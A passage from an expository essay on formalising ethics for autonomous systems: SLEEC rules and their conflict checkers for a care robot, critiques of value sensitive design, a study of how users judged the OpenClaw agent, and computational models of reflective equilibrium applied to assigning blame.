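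Representing autonomy as humanAssents leaves out whether the person's decision is fully autonomous. MedEthEx, the Andersons' advice program, could recommend challenging a refusal that was not. ALMI's rule has no such condition, although the robot is for people with cognitive impairments and the rule applies just after a fall, when anyone might be confused. The group could add a measure of confusion, but the robot would then need a way to detect it.

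### A fall and a fire

Rule R2 requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the person falls, refuses help, and then the smoke alarm goes off, R2 requires a call that R3 forbids.

Whether the robot can obey both rules depends on the timing. Suppose the fall happens at minute 0, the ban ends at minute *B*, and the alarm sounds at minute *s*. The robot then has until minute *s* + 2 to call. If *s* + 2 > *B*, it can wait for the ban to end and still call in time. Otherwise, the ban covers the whole two-minute window, and the robot has to break one of the rules.

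| Length of the ban | Alarms that make the rules clash |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | up to 2 minutes after the fall |
| 3 minutes | up to 1 minute after the fall |
| 1 minute | none |

Calinescu and colleagues set the ban at four minutes in their list of rules but at three in their discussion of the clash. They also say the clash arises whenever the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, which is too broad whichever length is used. Even with a four-minute ban, if the alarm sounds after two and a half minutes, the robot still has half a minute to call after the ban ends.

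They suggest shortening the ban to one minute. Part of R2's window then always lies outside the ban, so a prompt robot can obey both rules. A slow one could still be unable to obey both if the alarm came before the fall. For example, if the alarm sounded 90 seconds before the fall and the robot had not yet called, its remaining 30 seconds would all be within the ban.

Limiting the ban to one minute removes the clash, but the limit isn't based on anyone's view of how long a refusal should count. A person who has fallen, wants to be left alone and is in no danger from fire now gets one minute of protection instead of four. After that the robot may call, though no rule requires it to. A defeater that lifted the ban only when there was smoke would also have removed the clash and left the refusal intact in every other case. The software can detect a clash, but the people who wrote the rules have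 to choose between remedies that treat the person quite differently.

### What the two checkers detect

Two tools check for such faults. SLEEC-TK translates the rules into tock-CSP, a mathematical language for processes that interact over time, in which an event called "tock" marks each unit of time. A model checker then compares the rules in pairs. It reports a conflict if the agent cannot always obey both, as with R2 and R3, and a redundancy if obeying one always means obeying the other.

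LEGOS-SLEEC translates the rules into a form of first-order logic and analyses them together. It detects conflicts and redundancies. It also detects when a set of rules is insufficient, because it allows something the stakeholders want to prevent, or over-restrictive, because it rules out something the system is for. For these last two checks, someone also has to state what must never happen and what must remain possible.

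LEGOS-SLEEC finds that R3 is over-restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so humanAssents is false and the ban applies as if the person had refused. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person. Strictly, the ban ends after four minutes, but no rule would then require a call, so the robot might do nothing without breaking any rule.

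The remedy is a new measure, userResponsive, and a ban that applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot must therefore also be changed so that it can tell whether the person is responsive, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?" and using a perception program to check for an answer. The tool could detect the fault only because someone had written down that rescuing an unconscious person was part of the robot's purpose, and without that entry the rules would have passed.

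### Building the robot and checking it

In the implementation stage, engineers use the rules to label situations in the training data, such as falls with and without assent, as complying with a rule or breaking it. They also install the rules as guardrails, which are separate programs that monitor the robot while it runs and block forbidden actions. Engineers can replace a guardrail without retraining the whole robot, for example when an emergency protocol changes.

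Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail for R3 that lets a smoke alarm override the ban on calling. This is sensible, since the revised rules alone could make the robot wait up to a minute before reporting a fire. But the written rules don't include this priority, so the tools did not check it.

To verify the robot's behaviour, engineers draw it in RoboChart, a diagram language with a precise mathematical meaning, and software checks the diagram against the rules. In Calinescu and colleagues' example, the engineers have mistakenly let the robot finish what it is doing before it turns to an emergency. The software finds a sequence of events that breaks R3. The robot is fetching ingredients when the person falls. Three tocks, or minutes, pass before it abandons the task, and two more pass before the person assents and the robot calls. The call comes after five minutes instead of four.

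Other tools can generate the robot's code from a diagram that has passed, which narrows the gap between what the engineers verified and what the robot runs. Dennis and colleagues had no such link between their proofs and the physical robots in Winfield's arena. Both guarantees assume that the robot's perceptions are correct. If the camera misses a fall, the event HumanOnFloor never occurs and R3 never applies, so the robot can leave someone on the floor all night and still comply with its rules.

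### Keeping track of whose goal a rule serves

The wording of a finished rule doesn't show who wanted it or why. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) address this by deriving SLEEC rules from a model of stakeholders' goals. Functional goals cover what the system is for, normative goals cover the values it must respect, and adaptation goals cover how it should adapt when circumstances change. Each normative goal has a record of its source, principle and proxy.

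They tried this on a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. One normative goal, Vital Signs Consent, is based on medical ethics and data-protection law, with autonomy as its principle and consent as its proxy. Engineers break goals down into tasks, and software uses a fixed template to turn each task into rules. One rule sets when the task starts, another sets how soon it must be under way, and a third defines when it counts as achieved. If an event would interfere with the task, a further rule stops the task when that event occurs.

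LEGOS-SLEEC found a conflict between two of the generated rules. One requires outdoor monitoring to be under way within 300 seconds of starting, and the other requires it to stop if the patient switches to partial monitoring. If the patient switches at the wrong moment, the system cannot follow both rules. Because the rules come from a goal model, the engineers could trace the conflict to the functional goal of monitoring vital signs and the adaptation goal of adjusting to the patient's consent.

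Two requirements experts and the system's engineer then met to resolve it. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the whole system. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it once a patient moves to partial monitoring. They also removed the rule that stopped outdoor monitoring. Silva Junior and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that their method helps people negotiate.

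It also shows how a negotiation can go wrong. Vital Signs Consent, as written, restricts monitoring to the vital signs the patient has authorised. After the meeting, the system would still collect data that the patient had asked it not to collect, but in a form that protects the patient's identity. In van de Poel's terms, the participants had moved from privacy as control towards privacy as secrecy. Some patients might accept that, but only engineers took part in the meeting. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of the powerful and neglect everyone else.

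### What people want from an agent that acts for them

The care-robot and body-sensor teams asked what people value before anyone used the finished system. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what people said once an agent was working for them. The agent was OpenClaw, which is open source and was released in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and can edit files, spend money and contact other services.

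Ma and colleagues collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026. A language model kept only first-person accounts of using OpenClaw or trying to. GPT-5 mini then labelled each remaining post with one value, the part of the agent involved, whether the value was met and, where the post mentioned one, the outcome for the user. This left 73,093 posts. Twelve of the 21 possible values came from a list by Friedman and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues added the other nine, including affordability and meaningful human control.

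Autonomy (19.9% of posts) and dependability (19.8%) came up most, followed by affordability (14.0%), resource stewardship (8.9%) and universal usability (8.3%). Ma and colleagues sorted the 21 values into six groups, and users were much happier about some than others:

| Group of values | What it covers | Posts in which the value was met |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | The user's own goals and state while the agent acts | 77.3% |
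| Reviewability | Seeing, approving and answering for what the agent does | 53.9% |
| Affordable operation | Money and resources the agent consumes | 47.9% |
| Dependable operation | Whether the agent keeps working and can be repaired | 46.9% |
| Bounded reach | What the agent may access, and who controls that | 44.4% |
| Equitable access | Who can use the agent at all | 42.8% |

ALMI's designers treated autonomy as a reason to restrain the robot, but OpenClaw users who wrote about autonomy often wanted the agent to do more. One was getting theirs a phone number and a debit card. The same value therefore supports opposite requirements, depending on whether the agent's freedom threatens or extends the person's control.

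Many of the users' complaints were about the settings for what the agent could spend, what it could access and when it had to ask for approval. One user found that they had been paying for 48 automatic checks a day to see whether anything was scheduled. Ma and colleagues recommend a spending ceiling that the agent cannot exceed, because an alert comes only after the money is spent. Users were content to set a limit beforehand or review the work afterwards, but resented requests for approval in the middle of a task, especially for steps they had already approved. One user, whose agent ran on a machine without a screen, never saw the approval requests. A robot that asks a fallen person for assent also depends on a request made in the middle of a task.

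These figures describe posts by early adopters, some of whom may have posted many times. The labelling is also less certain than the decimals suggest. Six people checked the model's labels on 400 posts, but they could see those labels while deciding, and Ma and colleagues had used the same posts to develop the categories. The model labelled some categories less accurately than others. The study also leaves out most indirect stakeholders, such as somebody who received an unwanted email from another person's agent, because it kept only accounts by people who used the agent or tried to.

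### Whose values, and which of them are right?

Moerenhout, Hunter and Ballantyne (2026), in *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, describe an imaginary 81-year-old, Helena, who lives alone and recently fell. Her children want a camera in her living room and a pill box that reports whether she has taken her medicine. Helena refuses. She has not told them that she is in a relationship with a neighbour, or that she sometimes skips her diabetes medication when she feels unwell. Her children tell her to accept the monitoring or move into residential care.

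A designer who interviewed the family would learn that the children value safety and, if Helena was willing to explain, that she values privacy. The interviews would not settle whose wishes should prevail, or whether the children are entitled to want what they want. The main objection to value sensitive design is that it leaves such questions open. Moerenhout and colleagues argue that the method is poorly equipped to tell defensible values from preferences because it relies on stakeholders to identify the values. Van de Poel accepts the problem, because some people find it important to discriminate by race or gender, but that does not make discrimination valuable.

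One reply is to add some ethical theory. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren proposed a mid-level theory, a cluster of principles that serve as guidelines. The principles of Beauchamp and Childress, three of which the Andersons used in MedEthEx, would be an example. Moerenhout and colleagues doubt that such principles can handle the difficulties of assistive technology. Helena's case supports their doubt, because respect for autonomy favours her position but concern for her welfare may favour the camera.

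Van de Poel replies that designers should examine, in deliberation with others, whether there are good reasons to pursue each of the stakeholders' values, rather than accept those values without question or overrule them. He also notes that some critics say the approach lacks a moral basis, while others say it assumes universal values. He thinks committing the method to one moral theory would be a mistake because people disagree so much about ethics. Stakeholders might instead reach what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, agreeing on requirements while disagreeing about the reasons for them. For example, Helena and her children might all accept a fall alarm that she can switch off.

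This is a reasonable defence of not choosing a theory, but it leaves the hard decisions to the deliberation, and the result will depend on who takes part, what they know and how long they talk. The SLEEC process has the same problem. It adds laws and international standards to what stakeholders say, which excludes some indefensible preferences, but Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal criterion for when a set of rules is sufficient or when deliberation should stop.

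There is also little evidence about how well the approach works. Van de Poel finds few good examples of projects that addressed several values from start to finish and were then systematically evaluated, and no good method for testing whether a design embodies the values its makers intended. SLEEC tools partly fill this gap by testing whether a design obeys its rules, but they do not test whether the rules capture the values. R3, for example, did not capture them until someone thought of the case of an unconscious person.

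Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, object to settling so much in advance, arguing that approaches such as SLEEC rules don't account for how people's ethical preferences vary and change once a system is in use. They would keep law and safety as fixed limits and have systems negotiate the rest with the people around them while running. Calinescu and colleagues also want agents that adapt to individual users, but they point out that such agents would have to keep the guarantees established during development, and nobody yet knows how to ensure this. There is a good case for giving a care robot rules that someone has checked, even if they suit some people imperfectly.

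### When every rule holds and help does not come

Some supporters of value sensitive design present it as an alternative to arguing about responsibility. In *A Value-Sensitive Design Approach to Intelligent Agents*, Umbrello and De Bellis (2018) complain that people usually consider responsibility only after something has gone wrong. They argue that designing with values from the start avoids the difficulty of deciding who was morally responsible and who merely caused the harm. Good design will prevent some accidents, but when others happen, people will still ask who was responsible.

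Suppose ALMI's user lies unconscious on the floor with the television on. The robot asks "Are you okay?" and its voice recognition mistakes a line of television dialogue for the user's answer: "No, leave me alone". This makes userResponsive true and humanAssents false, so the robot does not call for help, and after a minute no rule requires it to. The robot has followed a consistent set of rules. The fault might lie with the supplier of the voice recognition, the group that accepted a spoken answer as a proxy for autonomy, or the engineers who never tested the robot in a noisy room. A goal model like the one by Silva Junior and colleagues would help an investigator find out who made each decision and why, but not which of them should have known better. Moerenhout and colleagues add that value sensitive design does not even make clear who is responsible for the quality of the ethical analysis.

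This is harder when other machines are involved. A SLEEC rule specifies what one agent should do, and everyone else appears in it only as the source of an event or a measure. Suppose a home-automation hub from another company blocks outgoing calls at night so that the user can sleep. The smoke alarm sounds, the robot places its call within two minutes, and the hub blocks it. Each device has followed its own rules, and each set of rules may be free of internal conflicts. An engineer with both sets could check them together and would probably find the problem, but the checker would show only that the rules conflict, not how to divide responsibility between the two companies. Planning with ranked values would help the robot choose what to do next, but it wouldn't settle that division either.

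Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, do represent other agents, each with its own goals, actions and possibly mistaken beliefs. They argue that value sensitive design has no formal treatment of value conflicts that are adversarial or change over time. In their model, a conflict exists when an agent, given its beliefs, has no strategy that clearly serves its goals better than the rest. For example, two cars approaching a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends are in conflict until they agree who goes first.

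Rakow and colleagues also distinguish delegating a conflict, which makes someone else responsible for resolving it, from transferring it, which hands over control. An automated car might delegate a conflict to its driver and transfer control a second before a collision. The driver would then have a forward-looking responsibility but no real chance to meet it. The model records who had the duty, but whether the driver is to blame depends on what they could still have done.

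## Reflective equilibrium as an algorithm

Value sensitive design leaves conflicts between values to deliberation. Reflective equilibrium is supposed to describe how one person deliberates well, but critics doubted that it was a definite method. In response, *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a version that a computer can run. Earlier formal work, such as Paul Thagard's on coherence, measured how well beliefs fit together but did not separate a person's beliefs from the theory meant to systematise them.

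### Sentences, commitments and theories

The model represents a topic as a fixed pool of sentences that includes the negation of every sentence in it. A fixed set of deductively valid arguments links the sentences. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. They need not take a view on every sentence, but they can never accept both a sentence and its negation. Their commitments may still conflict indirectly, for instance if two of them together entail the negation of a third.

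A theory is a set of sentences, called its principles, from the same pool. Unlike the commitments, a theory must be fully consistent. Its content is everything its principles entail. Any sentence can be a principle, however particular. This fits Rawls's view, which Knight quotes, that people have considered judgements "at all levels of generality".

Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with seven sentences, s1 to s7, to which they give no meaning. To make the example concrete, suppose the sentences concern the night when the care robot failed to bring a resident's heart tablet:

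- s1: People are to blame if, and only if, they knowingly did wrong.
- s2: Every person or company that contributed to a harm is to blame for it.
- s3: A visitor who switches off the robot out of spite is to blame, even if nobody misses a dose.
- s4: The nurse is not to blame for the missed dose.
- s5: The manager who put one nurse on two floors to save money is to blame.
- s6: The engineer who released the faulty update in good faith is to blame.
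- s7: The manufacturer is to blame.

Given the facts of the case, s1 entails s3, s4, s5 and the negation of s6, while s2 entails s5, s6, s7 and the negation of s4. So s1 and s2 cannot both be true. Because s1 covers people but not companies, it leaves s7 open, and s2 leaves s3 open because the visitor harmed nobody.

### Scoring a point of view

The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three criteria. Account measures how closely the commitments match the theory's content. Systematicity measures how few principles the theory needs to produce its content. Faithfulness measures how much of the person's initial commitments remains.

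All three use the function G(x) = 1 − x², so a perfect score is 1 and large deviations cost disproportionately more than small ones. To calculate account, the program goes through the sentences, treating each sentence and its negation as one item, and adds up penalties:

| Mismatch | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The theory entails something on which the person has no view | 0.3 |
| The person has a commitment that the theory leaves open | 1 |
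| The person has a commitment that the theory contradicts | 1 |

The program divides the total by the number of items, here seven, and applies G. It calculates faithfulness in the same way but compares the current commitments with the initial ones. Dropping or reversing an initial commitment adds 1 to the total, and introducing a new one adds nothing. For systematicity, the program subtracts one from the number of principles, divides the result by the number of sentences in the theory's content, and applies G. A theory with no principles scores 0.

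The overall score, which Beisbart and colleagues call achievement, is a weighted sum:

```
achievement = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness
```

The three weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. In the example they are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

### Two revisions and a stopping rule

The program alternates between two steps. It first holds the commitments fixed and chooses the theory that gives the highest achievement. It then holds the theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest achievement. If several options tie, it keeps the current one if that is among them, and otherwise picks one at random. It stops when neither step changes anything.

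The point where the algorithm stops is called a fixed point. A global optimum is a combination of commitments and theory that no other combination beats, given the same initial commitments. A full equilibrium state is a global optimum in which the theory entails every commitment and nothing else. Beisbart and colleagues also define a weaker equilibrium state, a global optimum in which the theory and the commitments need only be consistent.

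### Is the nurse to blame?

Suppose someone starts with s3 to s7 as commitments, blaming the visitor, the manager, the engineer and the manufacturer, and clearing the nurse. These judgements are consistent, and many people would share them, but neither s1 nor s2 fits them all.

A theory that simply repeated the five commitments as five principles would score well on account but badly on systematicity, with an achievement of 0.818. The principle s2 alone would score 0.952. The best theory combines s2 with s3, and the process continues from there:

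| Step | Change | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopt s2 and s3 as principles | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.970 |
| 2 | Bring the commitments into line with the theory | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3 | Drop s3 as a principle | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4 | Drop s3 as a commitment | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

In step 2 the person accepts s2, rejects s1 and reverses their judgement about the nurse, who contributed to the harm by not reading the log. The Andersons' program GenEth could not have reversed a judgement in this way.

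The program adopts s3 as a principle in step 1 but drops it in step 3. Leaving s3 out improves systematicity by the same amount in both steps, but it lowers account more in step 1 because G squares the mismatch. In step 1 the theory already fitted the commitments badly, and leaving out s3 would have raised the total penalty from 1.6 to 2.6 and lowered account by 0.086. In step 3 the fit is perfect, and leaving out s3 raises the penalty from 0 to 1 and lowers account by only 0.020.

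Steps 5 and 6 change nothing, so the process stops in a full equilibrium state. The person now blames everyone who contributed to the harm, including the nurse, and no longer has a view about the spiteful visitor.

There is another one. In step 1, a theory made up of s1 and s7 scores the same as one made up of s2 and s3, and the program chooses between them at random. If it picks s1 and s7, the same steps lead to a theory with s1 as its only principle. The person then clears both the nurse and the engineer and has no view about the manufacturer. The random choice therefore determines whether the person blames the nurse, even when the initial judgements and weights are the same.

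Most people would want a better principle than either, such as one that excuses failing in a duty that conflicted with a more important one. The program cannot adopt this principle because it is not in the pool, and somebody has to think of every candidate principle beforehand.

The result also depends on the weights. Dropping the judgement about the visitor in step 4 raises account by 1/49 and lowers faithfulness by 3/49, so it raises the weighted total only if account has more than three times the weight of faithfulness. The weights of 0.35 and 0.10 narrowly meet this condition. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.12 and systematicity 0.53, the person would keep the judgement about the visitor. The process would then stop at a global optimum that is not a full equilibrium, because the theory would not entail s3.

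Beisbart and colleagues run three other sets of initial commitments, all of which lead to s1:

- Someone who starts with only s3, s4 and s5 adopts s1 and concludes that the engineer is not to blame either.
- Someone who also starts with s2 has contradictory commitments, since s2 blames the nurse. The process gives up s2, because s1 fits the other three judgements.
- Someone who starts like the person in the main example, but clears the engineer, gives up only the judgement about the manufacturer.

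### Why the process stops, and where

A person can accept, reject or have no view on each of the seven sentences, which allows 3⁷, or 2,187, sets of commitments. The number of theories is also finite. The program keeps its current option in a tie, so it changes something only when the change raises the achievement score. It therefore never returns to an earlier state, and because the number of states is finite, it must eventually stop.

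The algorithm need not stop at the best combination of theory and commitments, because each step changes only one of the two. Someone who has settled on s2 and brought their commitments into line with it cannot get to s1. Changing only the theory or only the commitments would make the two contradict each other, which lowers the score, even if changing both would raise it.

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process can reach every global optimum from some set of initial commitments. Their proof assumes that the person starts with the optimum's own commitments, so it doesn't show that the process can reach the optimum from different ones.

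They also ran the process 500 times with random initial commitments on the same seven sentences. Of the fixed points, 95% were global optima, and 75% of those optima were full equilibrium states, so about 71% of all fixed points were full equilibria. In another 500 runs, they used the four sets of initial commitments and varied the weights at random. The figures fell to 88% and 65%, so about 57% of all fixed points were full equilibria.

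A person can follow every rule correctly and still reach a fixed point that is not a global optimum, so a better-scoring position exists. If following the rules is what justifies a view, the person's view is justified. But if the rules are only a means of finding high-scoring positions, the person has reason to keep looking. Beisbart and colleagues mostly take the second view, and point out that the literature had paid too little attention to the choice between the two.

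### Testing the model on 576,000 set-ups

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran the model on a much wider range of problems than the easy test of seven sentences with two obvious rival principles. They generated 50 random sets of arguments for each of four pool sizes, from six to nine sentences plus their negations. For each pool size they also drew 20 random sets of initial commitments. Combining these with 36 settings of the weights, from 0.1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, and four variants of the model gave 576,000 set-ups. When a tie occurred, they followed every branch instead of picking one. They had to cut off 2,765 set-ups that produced too many branches or steps.

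The variants differ in how they score mismatches and how they search. Freivogel and Cacean found no stated reason for squaring the mismatches, so they also tried a linear version with G(x) = 1 − x. Because nobody can survey every possible theory at each step, they also tried a local search, in which each step can change the person's attitude to only one sentence.

| Variant | Fixed points that are global optima | Global optima that the process reaches | Fixed points that are full equilibria |
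|---|---|---|---|
| Original (squared, full search) | 76% | 49% | 9% |
| Linear, full search | 73% | 33% | 23% |
| Squared, local search | 33% | 27% | 5% |
| Linear, local search | 45% | 14% | 20% |

These percentages count each fixed point once per set-up, however many branches lead to it. When Freivogel and Cacean counted every branch separately, the linear variant with local search reached full equilibrium 48% of the time, while the other three figures hardly changed or rose by a few points.

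The original model reached full equilibrium far less often than in the 2021 tests. The search is not the main reason, since only 11.5% of the global optima for these problems and weights were full equilibria. In the rest, theory and commitments did not match completely. The 2021 example was probably favourable, since two of its seven sentences each entail four others and the first test gave faithfulness a low weight.

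For the linear variants, Freivogel and Cacean prove that if account has more weight than faithfulness, every global optimum is a full equilibrium. If faithfulness has more weight, the person gives up none of their initial commitments. This is because bringing one initial commitment into line with the theory always raises account by the same amount and lowers faithfulness by the same amount, so if one such change improves the overall score, every such change does. In the squared version, each further change lowers faithfulness more than the last, and the share of full equilibria rises gradually with the weight of account.

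The model did better at removing contradictions. Freivogel and Cacean report that about 55% of the random initial commitments were consistent, compared with 74% to 77% of the commitments in global optima.

Freivogel and Cacean draw no general conclusion about how well the model performs. No variant was best by every criterion, and none did badly enough for them to rule out. Results depended on the weights, the size of the pool, the arguments and the initial commitments, so an average over all of these does not predict how the model will do on a particular problem. Someone with independent reasons for particular weights could look up how the variants perform with those weights.

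Freivogel and Cacean also warn against extrapolating to realistic debates. A philosopher's reconstruction of Judith Thomson's paper on the trolley problem needed 25 sentences, not counting negations. They calculate that a full search would then have to compare about 850 billion candidates each time it revised the commitments. Local search is meant for such cases, but the share of its results that were global optima fell as the pool of sentences grew. They also found that the measure of systematicity is flawed, because it gives any theory with a single principle a perfect score, even if the theory entails nothing beyond itself.

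### Ten agents, up to ten equilibria

If one person can reach different equilibria, a group may find it hard to agree. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model to test how often ten simulated agents, each working alone, reach the same principle.

In the model, a case is a string of five yes-or-no features. For a case of possible blame, these might be whether there was harm, whether the person contributed, whether they had a duty, whether they could have acted otherwise, and whether they were free of any weightier duty. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance. With YYYYY as the central case and a tolerance of 0.2, an agent accepts YYYYY and every case that differs from it in one feature, and rejects the rest. An agent is in equilibrium when it has accepted or rejected all 32 possible cases and its principle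 fits every verdict. Excluding trivial principles, there are 128 possible equilibria, so two agents choosing at random would agree less than 1% of the time.

For some cases, there is an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the agent can move the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case. The nurse's case is YYYYN, because there was a weightier duty. The principle above counts it as blameworthy, but the intuition is that it is not. An agent that prefers to move the central case can exclude the nurse's case by changing any one of the central case's first four features from Y to N. Unless it ranks the features by importance, it picks one of the four at random. Two agents with the same principle, case and intuition can therefore change different features, and their later choices may increase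 the difference between them.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the process so that every agent reaches equilibrium, but the community rarely agreed. When the ten agents started with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Even the best results with different starting principles were worse than the worst results with a shared one.

Agents that started with the same principle diverged less, but they still ended up further apart the more intuitions they had, because each intuition could create another conflict that they had to choose how to resolve. Agents that preferred to change their tolerance agreed more often than those that preferred to move the central case, because there are only four non-trivial tolerances for any central case. But some of them reduced their tolerance so far that they accepted no cases.

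The agents did not often reach the same equilibrium unless they shared nearly everything: the starting principle, the habits for handling conflicts, the ranking of features, the number of intuitions and the order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried intuitions that followed a pattern, so that every intuitively acceptable case had a particular feature. This helped only if agents had intuitions about roughly a tenth of the cases or fewer.

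Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath had argued that people may reach different equilibria because they start from different places. These simulations suggest that even a common starting point does not guarantee the same equilibrium. They probably exaggerate the effect, however, by assuming that an agent can never reopen a case it has accepted or rejected. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this rule because it guarantees that each agent reaches equilibrium, but it also makes early differences permanent. If the agents could have revised their verdicts, some of them might have converged again.

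In a later paper, Baumgaertner and Lassiter let agents tell one another how they had classified each case, which the others could treat as a precedent. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in their introduction to the Synthese collection that includes the paper, report that groups with more communication were more likely to converge on one principle. But precedents can also spread mistakes, so agreement reached this way is weaker evidence that the principle is right than agreement among people who worked separately.

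### Reshuffled prejudices

Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium seems to be no more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Beisbart and colleagues answer that how far this is true in the model depends on the weights, since more of the initial view survives when faithfulness counts for more. In the main example, the person gave up two of five initial judgements and adopted a principle they had not held before, which is more than reshuffling. But the initial commitments still determined which principles could be adopted, and the model does not test whether those commitments were any good.

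Others object that the method is too permissive. An algorithm with fixed weights does rule out most positions, but someone has to choose the weights, and Beisbart and colleagues leave open how. Certain weights may be part of what reflective equilibrium means, the weights may depend on the topic, or each person may set their own. They acknowledge that the last option would make the method seem quite arbitrary. Anyone who wanted to keep blaming the visitor could raise the weight of faithfulness to 0.12. Unless there are independent reasons for particular weights, the model only moves the permissiveness into the choice of weights, although people can at least see it there.

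Kelly and McGrath raise a related objection. If moral questions have true answers, they argue, a good method should bring careful people closer together. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) used the Beisbart model to test whether reflective equilibrium does this. As Brun and colleagues summarise the results, one person's branches often led to a unique outcome, but people with different initial views seldom reached the same one. Their positions did, however, end closer together than they started, and were less often incompatible. Far fewer positions could be equilibria than could be starting points, so the method does not justify just anything. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is a pluralist account of justification, on which several positions may be equally justified.

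Pluralism is harder to accept when someone has to act on a judgement. If blaming the nurse and clearing the nurse are equally justified, the nursing home manager who has to decide whether to give a warning needs some further reason to choose between them.

Two other papers in the collection consider how to reach more agreement. Folke Tersman argues that when people who are equally well placed to judge something disagree about it, none of them should use their judgement about it as a starting point. This removes one source of divergence, but as Tersman accepts, it also leaves fewer judgements for deciding between theories, so more theories may tie. Richard Lohse uses a version of the Beisbart model with local search to simulate citizens with different moral doctrines. The citizens are more likely to converge on a shared conception of justice if more of the doctrines entail it. Agreement then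 depends on how the doctrines are related, which the citizens cannot change by reasoning more carefully.

Beisbart and Brun argue in the same collection that one version of the method can meet all the standard objections, provided its defenders stop tying it to the view that coherence alone justifies beliefs. *Reflective equilibrium and moral objectivity* disputes two defences of the method, that it can secure moral objectivity and, as a fallback, that there is no reasonable alternative.

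Some of the disagreement is about what the method is. Dellsén's *Probabilifying Reflective Equilibrium* drops the steps and defines only the end state. A person with degrees of belief in various claims is in equilibrium when they are prepared to accept exactly what follows from the most probable of the theories that are as comprehensive as possible. This definition has no weights for account or faithfulness, but it requires the person to have degrees of belief already and gives no procedure for improving incoherent ones.

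### Facts behind the arguments

In the example, the program treats "the nurse is not to blame" as a symbol, s4, with no meaning. It does not work out whether the nurse contributed to the harm, knew about the risk or could have prevented it. Whoever wrote that s2 entails the negation of s4 had already decided that leaving the log unread was a contribution.

According to Brun and colleagues, Manuel Cordes makes a similar point about reflective equilibrium in general, that a principle fits a judgement about a case only given certain beliefs about the facts. If the robot's log turned out to have been blank that night, reading it would have made no difference, and the argument from s2 to the nurse's blame would fail. Someone would then have to change the model's arguments by hand before running it again. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that the arguments can include background theories in this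 way, which brings the model closer to a wide reflective equilibrium, but those theories stay fixed throughout.

The model therefore justifies views on a topic, and contains no actions, outcomes or other agents. A robot could not use it to decide whether to fetch a tablet, because the model cannot represent what would happen next. It also doesn't represent the nurse, the manager and the engineer as agents whose choices combined to cause the harm. It could help someone defend a principle for dividing the blame among them, but applying that principle would require a separate account of what each did and could have done.

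## Assigning responsibility for a medical error by coherence

Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Attributing Responsibility in AI-Induced Incidents*, use reflective equilibrium to decide who is responsible when an AI system gives a wrong diagnosis, a doctor bases the treatment on it, and the patient is harmed. Their program takes a list of claims about the case, including claims about who is responsible, and selects which ones to accept together.

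Ge and Zhu use "responsibility" to mean blameworthiness for something that has already happened. They wanted a general method for the problem of many hands because they found earlier proposals either too abstract to apply or unsuitable for machines. One proposal uses weighted votes to divide responsibility among people who decide together, but an AI system doesn't vote.

### A network of thirty claims

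The investigators first list everyone who might be responsible. Ge and Zhu consider the AI's developer, the doctor and the AI itself, and leave out the manufacturer, whoever collected the patient's data, and the possibility that the patient ignored the prescription. For each candidate, there is one claim that it is responsible and another that it is not. Ge and Zhu include the AI because philosophers disagree about whether it can be a moral agent, and they would rather use the method to weigh the arguments than exclude the AI beforehand.

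The investigators then collect claims that bear on these, which may be facts about the incident, moral theories, analogies with similar cases, or opposing opinions. Each claim must already have some justification, even if it is only that people find the claim intuitively right. The network in Ge and Zhu's example has 30 claims.

Each link joins two claims and has a weight. The program satisfies a supporting link by accepting both claims or rejecting both, and a conflicting link by accepting one and rejecting the other. The coherence score is the total weight of the satisfied links. Ge and Zhu give every link a weight of 1, so the score is the number of satisfied links.

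Three claims are enough to show how this works:

- The algorithm had a design error.
- The developer is responsible.
- The developer is not responsible.

A supporting link joins the first two claims, and a conflicting link joins the second and third. Accepting the first two and rejecting the third satisfies both links and scores 2, the maximum. Accepting all three scores 1 because it leaves the conflicting link unsatisfied.

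### Where the score comes from

Ge and Zhu took this score from the philosopher Paul Thagard's work on coherence. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) gave it a general form and showed that it fits about a dozen kinds of problem, including choosing between scientific theories, interpreting ambiguous pictures, and reaching reflective equilibrium in ethics.

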